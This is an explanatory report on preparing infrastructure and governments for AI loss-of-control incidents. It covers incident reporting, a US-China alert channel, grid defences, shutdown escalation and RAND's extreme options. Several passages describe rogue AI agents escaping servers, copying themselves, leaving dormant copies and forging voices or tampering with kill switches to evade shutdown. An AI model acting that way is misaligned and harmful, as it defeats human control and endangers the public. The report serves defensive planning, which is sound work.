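- Governments, developers and others should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
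- Developers should write down who must tell whom when a warning sign appears, and practise it regularly.
- Governments should consider making developers report AI risks and incidents, and should give employees a protected way to speak up.
- Governments should improve the sharing of information, including information about who is using large amounts of computing power.

California and New York have since made some reporting mandatory, but mostly for incidents that have already done harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels are one attempt at agreed criteria, though no government is known to have tied its emergency powers to them.

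### China's plans

China covers AI risks in its general system for handling disasters. Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued detailed guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks generated by AI, and four levels of severity. They recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A company's response follows the same four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics: preparedness, early warning, rescue and recovery.

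This gives China an advantage because its officials would not have to invent a chain of command during the emergency. Since November 2025, operators of its critical infrastructure have also had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. But the AI guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparedness for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because most existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. They suggest that the authorities and the companies that own large computers jointly monitor for signs that an AI is copying itself. This would cover the cloud provider's part of the problem better than American or European reporting law does.

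### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI that escaped in one country could attack another within minutes, and the second country's government might mistake the attack for an act of war by the first. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing for this reason.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Within a week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology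 "super intelligence".

Very little is public about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries still planned to establish it. He has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

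*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that the two capitals "need a habit of talking" before a crisis. That seems right, because a government would have strong reasons not to warn others about its own AI. Doing so would mean admitting a failure, revealing something about its most advanced models and perhaps accepting blame for the damage. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments then agreed to a treaty that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

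Radiation that drifts over a border can be traced to its source, but an AI attack might not be, so a government could stay silent and hope that nobody would trace the agents to it. A government that received a warning would have doubts about it, because a state that was about to attack could first claim that one of its AIs had escaped. The warning would be easier to believe if it included evidence the government could check, such as the addresses of the servers the agents were using or samples of the model's writing.

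## What preparations would give people more time?

In the invented example from the beginning, circuit breakers at three substations open without a command, and the utility needs 46 minutes to respond but has 15. Even a prompt warning is little use to it. Preparation can shorten each delay in the warning-time inequality, and it can also delay the harm. American policy has been moving in this direction. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in recent years from preventing cyberattacks to withstanding them.

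The same response took 14 minutes with an agreed trigger and a switch that isolates the control network. The table adds two more preparations, one at a time. All times are in minutes and are invented.

| Preparation added | Detect | Verify | Decide | Act | Total | Time to serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 46 | 15 |
| Agreed trigger and isolating switch | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
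| Independent sensor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Grid that can split into self-sufficient parts | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 25 |

The sensor increases the margin for error from one minute to nine. Splitting the grid instead slows the harm, even if nobody has noticed an attack.

### Earlier detection and faster verification

A *data diode* is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical design, the control network's end has a light source and the receiving end has only a light detector, so no software there can send anything back. A diode is one way to follow CISA's advice about letting an AI read data without controlling equipment. If operators have to cut off the control network, they can leave the diode in place so outside analysts can keep looking for the intruder.

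One drawback of a diode is that engineers can no longer fix a fault from home. Software updates also have to come in some other way, often on a laptop or memory stick, which can carry malware. Stuxnet probably got into the Natanz plant on a removable drive. A diode also transmits false readings as readily as true ones.

Operators therefore need a few sensors that share no network, password or supplier with the control system. Some are cheap, such as the recorders in the University of Tennessee's FNET/GridEye network, which plug into ordinary wall sockets and measure the grid's frequency. An intruder who has falsified every reading in a control room can't falsify the frequency at those sockets. But frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, so it reveals an imbalance without showing which line is overloaded. The recorders also get their time from GPS, so they are less useful when GPS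 is jammed. To check one particular breaker, a camera with its own battery and radio link might be enough.

Verification also goes faster if the operator knows whom to ask. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government set up an AI emergency response unit and at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and that officials regularly interview AI companies' employees. A good hotline could have helped Hugging Face work out whose agents had attacked it.

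### Channels that avoid the phone network

Officials can't verify or coordinate anything if they can't trust their phones. The main alternatives have very different weaknesses.

| Channel | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority telephone service | Congested networks | It uses the same network as everyone else |
| Satellite telephone | Broken or compromised local masts and cables | A call to an ordinary phone still ends on the public network |
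| High-frequency radio | Loss of every commercial network | It is slow, and easy to overhear or jam |
| Courier | Loss of networks and radio | Every 60 km takes about an hour by road |

CISA runs priority calling services for landlines and mobile phones. An authorised user dials a code, and the call goes ahead of other people's when the network is busy. This helps in a hurricane, when congestion is the usual problem, but it doesn't protect calls from an intruder inside the phone company.

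High-frequency radio (3 to 30 megahertz) reaches much further than ordinary two-way radio because a layer of the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to Earth. Operators hundreds of kilometres apart can talk with no mast, cable or satellite between them. The range changes with the time of day and solar activity, so they need practice. CISA coordinates a network of these stations, called SHARES, that government agencies and infrastructure companies can use in an emergency.

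Officials could send their plan by courier to keep it from an AI that was reading their email. A courier would be far too slow when breakers are opening. But in the other half of the original example, officials needed 120 hours to deal with an unexplained cloud account and had 216, so a three-hour drive would hardly matter.

None of these channels proves who is speaking. One solution is a sheet of codes that control centres exchange by hand before any emergency. Suppose East and West have the same sheet, with a different six-digit number for each order on each day. An impostor's guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A single number for the whole day would be much weaker, because an intruder on the line could wait for East to send "stay connected" with the correct number, change the order to "disconnect", and pass the number on. Each centre crosses off a number after using it,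 so that nobody can replay it. The sheet doesn't help if someone photographs it, and an intruder can still block the message.

### What the grid's own drills found

GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American power grid, takes place every two years. NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, runs it through its information-sharing centre. Three exercises in a row have led to recommendations about communications.

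According to HSToday, participants in the November 2021 exercise found that a combined cyber and physical attack "severely strained" communications and that this could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". Utility Dive reported that grid operators had backups, but that a senior CISA official stressed the need to know the minimum each site requires to restore power. A utility needs to know this to decide how many radios to buy.

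The 2023 exercise involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The American Public Power Association reported that the exercise's recommendations included evaluating other technologies for the voice calls needed to run the grid, and improving how critical data is sent between control centres.

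The latest exercise, on 18–20 November 2025, involved more than 370 organisations, 48 per cent more than in 2023. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats (RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026). In its report, released on 2 March 2026, NERC again asked for better communication, this time between the coordinators who oversee large parts of the grid and the council that represents the industry's executives in dealings with government (ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*).

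Organisers design these exercises to overwhelm participants, so it isn't surprising that problems keep turning up. The recommendations also changed from keeping people in contact at all to improving how two particular groups work together, which may be a sign of progress. However, GridEx mainly tests plans and people, and it can't establish whether a backup radio would work near a jammer or whether staff would spot a perfect imitation of their boss's voice. The next exercise is in 2027, and two years is a long gap when AI is improving this quickly.

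### Faster decisions

The RAND players who faced a rogue AI did not know which systems to disconnect first. A utility can settle such questions in advance by writing down triggers. A useful trigger specifies what an operator must observe, who then acts, what that person does and when the step expires. For example, if breakers open without a command at two substations, and a camera confirms it at one of them, the shift supervisor disconnects all remote access for an hour. The supervisor doesn't have to call anyone first, and if the alarm was false, the utility has only gone without remote access for an hour.

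The same list should include what to do when no messages arrive. A repair crew that has heard nothing for 30 minutes could drive to an assigned substation and wait there, ready to operate it by hand. This gets crews into position without anyone having to reach them, but it also lets an AI move them by jamming their radios. The planned step should therefore do no harm if an attacker triggers it.

Agreed triggers suit small, reversible steps because even weak evidence can justify them, as the false-alarm calculation showed. They are much less suitable for shutting down a region's data centres, because that decision depends on circumstances nobody can list in advance.

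### Faster action by hand

After a cyberattack in December 2015, Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand and restored power within six hours. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv by opening breakers at a single transmission substation, and staff restored it by hand in a little over an hour. Both cases are strong evidence for the value of manual operation, because the crews could restore power without first removing the intruders or repairing any software.

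The speed depends on how many people are available. Suppose a utility has 60 unstaffed substations and each visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. Ten crews would need

$$\frac{60}{10}\times 45 = 270\text{ minutes}$$

or four and a half hours. Five crews would need nine. Substations have batteries to power their breakers and protective equipment when the grid is down, and these commonly last about eight hours. With only five crews, some stations would run out of battery power before anybody arrived.

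Critics of this plan point out that manual skills decay. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company switched many plants to manual operation, and some retired workers came back to help. In ten years, fewer retired workers will remember how to run a plant without computers. Some newer equipment, such as a group of 40 battery sites that must be adjusted every second, also can't usefully be run by hand.

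Regular practice is the remedy for lost skills. A utility could run one substation by hand for a shift every month and record how long each task takes. Those times would replace some of the guesses in its plan. The practice costs wages and carries a small risk of mistakes. For equipment that people can't run, the utility needs a simple conventional controller that can take over, even if it performs less well.

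### Slower harm: splitting the grid

A large grid lets regions share spare power, but it also lets a failure spread. Engineers can limit the spread by running part of the grid separately, which they call *islanding*. The difficulty comes in the first second. If an island has too little generation, its frequency falls at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the missing power and $S$ is the total rating of the running generators. $H$ is how many seconds the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full rated power.

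Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts, its generators have a total rating of 100 megawatts but are producing only 80, and $H$ is four seconds. On a 60-hertz grid, the frequency would fall by 1.5 hertz per second. It would be half a hertz too low after a third of a second, and generators start to disconnect if it falls much further. Automatic relays therefore have to cut off 20 megawatts of demand before anyone could react. Engineers must choose beforehand which customers will lose power, because otherwise the relays may cut off the hospital.

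Whole countries have shown that islanding can work. On 24 February 2022, Ukraine disconnected its grid from those of Russia and Belarus for a planned three-day test. Russia invaded within hours, and Ukraine and Moldova ran together as an island for about three weeks, until they joined the European grid on 16 March. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Russian system and ran on their own for just over a day before joining the European grid.

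Those grids had large power stations and years of preparation. A small town has less spinning machinery, so the frequency of its grid changes faster, and many solar panels shut down when they lose the wider grid's signal. Islanding also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the town's own control system.

### Slower harm: keeping time without GPS

A good backup clock gives people more time during jamming because it keeps phones and grid measurements working while police look for the jammer. A good atomic clock stays accurate enough for days on its own, but then it needs to get the time from another source.

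Optical fibre can deliver a time signal. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a signal sent 100 km arrives 500 microseconds late. The equipment corrects for this by timing a round trip and dividing by two. That works if both directions are equally long, but if the return path is 1 km longer, the correction is wrong by 2.5 microseconds, which exceeds the limit for the strictest phone networks. Engineers can measure the difference and allow for it, but it may change if someone later reroutes the cable. The method also depends on the fibre network, which an intruder might control.

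Ground-based radio can distribute time without the fibre network. The best-known system, eLoran, broadcasts at about 100 kilohertz from very tall masts. Its signal is so much stronger than GPS signals that jamming it over a wide area would take a large, conspicuous transmitter. The United States shut down its older Loran network in 2010. In 2018, Congress ordered a new land-based backup for GPS time with a target of two years, but the government missed that target.

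In 2020, the US Department of Transportation tested 11 technologies that might back up GPS. It found that none could replace everything GPS does, and recommended using several together. A fault on 26 January 2016 had already shown why a second source is useful. Some GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, which set off alarms at telecommunications companies for about 12 hours. The signals were strong and came from the right satellites, so a receiver that used only GPS would have had difficulty detecting the error. A receiver that compared GPS with a time signal from fibre or eLoran could have rejected the wrong time.

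### Automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

In a May 2026 framework for managing loss of control, Gruetzemacher says that accidents and hostile AIs need different kinds of response. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, breaking the connection between them ends the danger. *Circuit-breakers* do this automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range.

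A hostile AI would adapt, so resetting quickly would let it resume. Against it, Gruetzemacher proposes *escalation*, in which authorized people choose increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | Circuit-breaker for an accident | Escalation against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
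| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches; pauses for human approval | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions | Splitting up national networks; emergency controls on computing | Shutting down networks; denying the AI data centres |
| 2: emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutting down power or industrial production |

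As a rule, officials should move to a higher class only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the response would.

Gruetzemacher also says the response should work even if detection and verification work poorly, since some incidents may be too fast for people. This is convincing for circuit-breakers, because a relay that responds to falling frequency works equally well whether the cause is an AI, a thief or a fallen tree. It is much less convincing for the most severe steps. He requires extremely confident verification before anyone shuts down power, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Officials also have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose a column, and he acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to tell.

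The strongest objection to any shutdown mechanism is that an attacker may use it. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit-breaker fail safe, disconnecting the system if somebody tampers with it. That rule works well for an AI's access to battery controls, but on a power line to a hospital it would let an AI cause a blackout by tampering with the circuit-breaker. Tampering should therefore, by default, cut off the AI and remote access but leave the electricity on.

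For energy infrastructure, he suggests a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass through a network, with two people present to authorise a restart. An AI would then have to deceive someone at the site. It could do this with a forged voice, so it would be wise to require two people and a code from the sheet for the shutdown as well.

Ending a response too early is also dangerous. A hostile AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and wait for the networks to come back. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when agents escaped again within two days of the server coming back online. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a restricted safe mode and keeping them there until investigators finish checking. This protects the public but prolongs the outage.

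### When disconnection can kill

Long outages are dangerous in themselves. *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, a RAND study by Kane, Webber and colleagues, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves half of the Washington area without power for 72 hours in December, and hundreds of people die from the cold. According to the study, backup power at hospitals, airports and other vital sites often lasts at most 48 hours, so the third day could be much worse than the first two.

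This is a decisive argument against cutting off electricity on weak evidence, but a weak one against disconnecting remote access, which leaves the power on. Authorities can also reduce the harm beforehand by storing more fuel and keeping lists of people who depend on medical equipment at home. These preparations would also help in power cuts that AI didn't cause. New Zealand's Electricity Authority ran a drill in 2026 for a severe solar storm, and its *Industry Exercise 2026 report* has a section on customers who depend on medical equipment.

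Preparation of this kind saves time in a less obvious way. In the earlier example, shutting down a region's data centres by mistake cost $5 billion and waiting during a real attack cost $20 billion, so officials needed to be at least 20 per cent sure. If backup arrangements reduced the cost of a mistake to $1 billion, the threshold would be

$$\frac{1}{1+20}\approx 5\text{ per cent}$$

Officials could then act on weaker evidence, which usually arrives sooner. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable, and that this might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. This deterrent effect is speculative because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances of success before acting.

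### RAND's extreme options

If an AI had already spread around the world, local switches might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

- *Electromagnetic pulse.* Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would send out pulses that damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and the buildings around data centres might protect the computers anyway. The pulses could wreck the power grid, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.
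- *Shutting down the internet.* This would cripple payments, public safety and industrial control, and would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative routes. It might slow an AI's spread but would not remove it, and people would have to finish the job without the internet.
- *Releasing other AI programs.* Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would hunt it down. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative. A hunter that people could reliably control might be too weak to win, and a built-in kill switch would give the rogue AI something to exploit.

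He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, even if the government accepted enormous damage. He therefore puts more weight on preventing the situation and on planning with other countries and companies before a crisis.

Vermeer calls the paper preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as splitting networks or cutting power to a data centre. He expects these to work better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities know where the AI is running. His findings are a good reason to invest in earlier detection, because the options are much worse once an AI has spread.

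### What a small utility can afford

To use invented figures, a $200,000 package of sensors, radios and training would cost 40 cents per customer at a utility with 500,000 customers, but $40 per customer at one with 5,000. The small towns whose water systems intruders entered in the summer of 2026 had not even changed their default passwords, so they are unlikely to buy atomic clocks. Some of the centres that share information about threats have also started charging membership fees after funding cuts, according to the CSIS essay.

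Small utilities could share the costs. Twenty of them, for example, might pay for one monitoring team and agree to lend one another crews. But an intruder who got into the shared team's systems might reach all twenty, which is another reason to send it data through one-way links. Governments have good reason to pay for part of this, because when a utility helps stop a wide attack, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work if a criminal or a hostile state were directing it.

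Drills are becoming easier for smaller organisations to join. SecurityWeek attributes part of the growth in the GridEx drill to new ways of taking part. Other preparations cost very little: new passwords, a printed list of phone numbers, a sheet of codes and an agreed rule for disconnecting remote access. A small waterworks may also be easier to run by hand than a large one. One person can run three pumps and a tower from the switches on the wall, provided she has done it before.
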